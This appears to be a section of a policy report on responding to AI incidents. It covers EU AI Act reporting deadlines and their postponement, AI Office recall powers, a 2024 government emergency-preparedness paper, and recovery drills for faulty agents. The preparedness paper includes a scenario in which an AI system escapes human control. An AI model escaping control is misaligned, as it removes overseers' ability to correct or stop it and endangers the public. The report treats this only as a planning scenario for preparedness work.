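Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), an incident is resolved once the provider has taken steps to repair the harm "if possible" and has assessed and reduced the related risks. A provider could therefore close a case even if some of the harm was permanent.

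The duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems will start later than planned. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, published in 2025, gave August 2026 as the starting date. Amendments published in July 2026 postponed most high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products already covered by their own EU safety laws. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* applies the new dates to incident reporting as well.

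The legal text is less direct. Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the amended text, which postpones the sections that define high-risk systems and set their requirements but does not mention Article 73, which covers incident reporting. Read literally, Article 73 has applied since August 2026, but to a category of system whose definition is not yet in force. The practical result is probably the same as if Article 73 had been postponed too. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the high-risk requirements will not cover a system already on the market before December 2027 unless its provider substantially modifies it.

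The amendments also made the AI Office solely responsible for most AI systems whose provider made the underlying model, which would include many agents. Under the official text on EUR-Lex, the office can restrict or recall such a system, but must notify the national authority first. If a national authority asks the office to act, the office has up to four months to say whether it will.

None of these deadlines would help stop a fault within hours. At 500,000 actions an hour, the agents in the example would take 24 million actions in two days and 180 million in 15. The deadlines also start only when the provider knows about the incident, so an unnoticed fault produces no report. For a fast response, a public notice from the provider within the first hour would be more useful. It should name the affected versions and the time the fault began, so customers know which actions to check. It should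 also be readable without a login, unlike CrowdStrike's early advisory in 2024.

### Government emergency plans

In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined how ready the American government was for a sudden AI threat to national security. They considered three scenarios: an AI system escapes human control, a foreign actor steals a powerful model, and users bypass a public model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon. They noted that the government's National Preparedness Report did not cover AI risks, and made ten recommendations.

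The paper dates from the same month as the CrowdStrike outage, but none of its scenarios involves an ordinary mistake in a popular product. Some of its proposals would still be useful after such a mistake, including a government hotline with trained staff, a unit for AI emergencies, written plans with clear triggers, regular drills, and a definite division of responsibility among agencies. In the loss-of-control scenario, worried employees at an AI company do not know whom in government to contact. A hospital whose AI agent had begun to make strange changes to patient records could have the same problem.

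Other parts would need to change. Wasil and colleagues want the emergency unit to forecast dangerous capabilities and alert national security advisers. After a faulty update, the unit would have more use for a list of which hospitals, airports and banks depend on which model, and telephone numbers for the engineers at each provider. A trigger based on a model's abilities would also miss the fault, because an update can make an agent perform worse without making it more capable. The number of hospitals or emergency call centres reporting trouble would be a better trigger.

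Later research focuses more on the agents themselves. *Clawed and Dangerous* recommends that when organisations first deploy an agent, they write a recovery plan with steps for raising the alarm, disabling the agent and restoring an earlier version. It also proposes judging products partly by how quickly users can recover from a failure. It presents these as guidelines drawn from patterns in earlier research, not as proven methods.

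A drill would be one way to find out what recovery would require. A provider could add a harmless error to a test version of its agent, have a few volunteer customers run it on copies of their data, and tell only the organisers when the error would begin. The organisers could then time each stage, from the first alarm to the last corrected record. They could also have responders repeat the drill with the provider's AI switched off.
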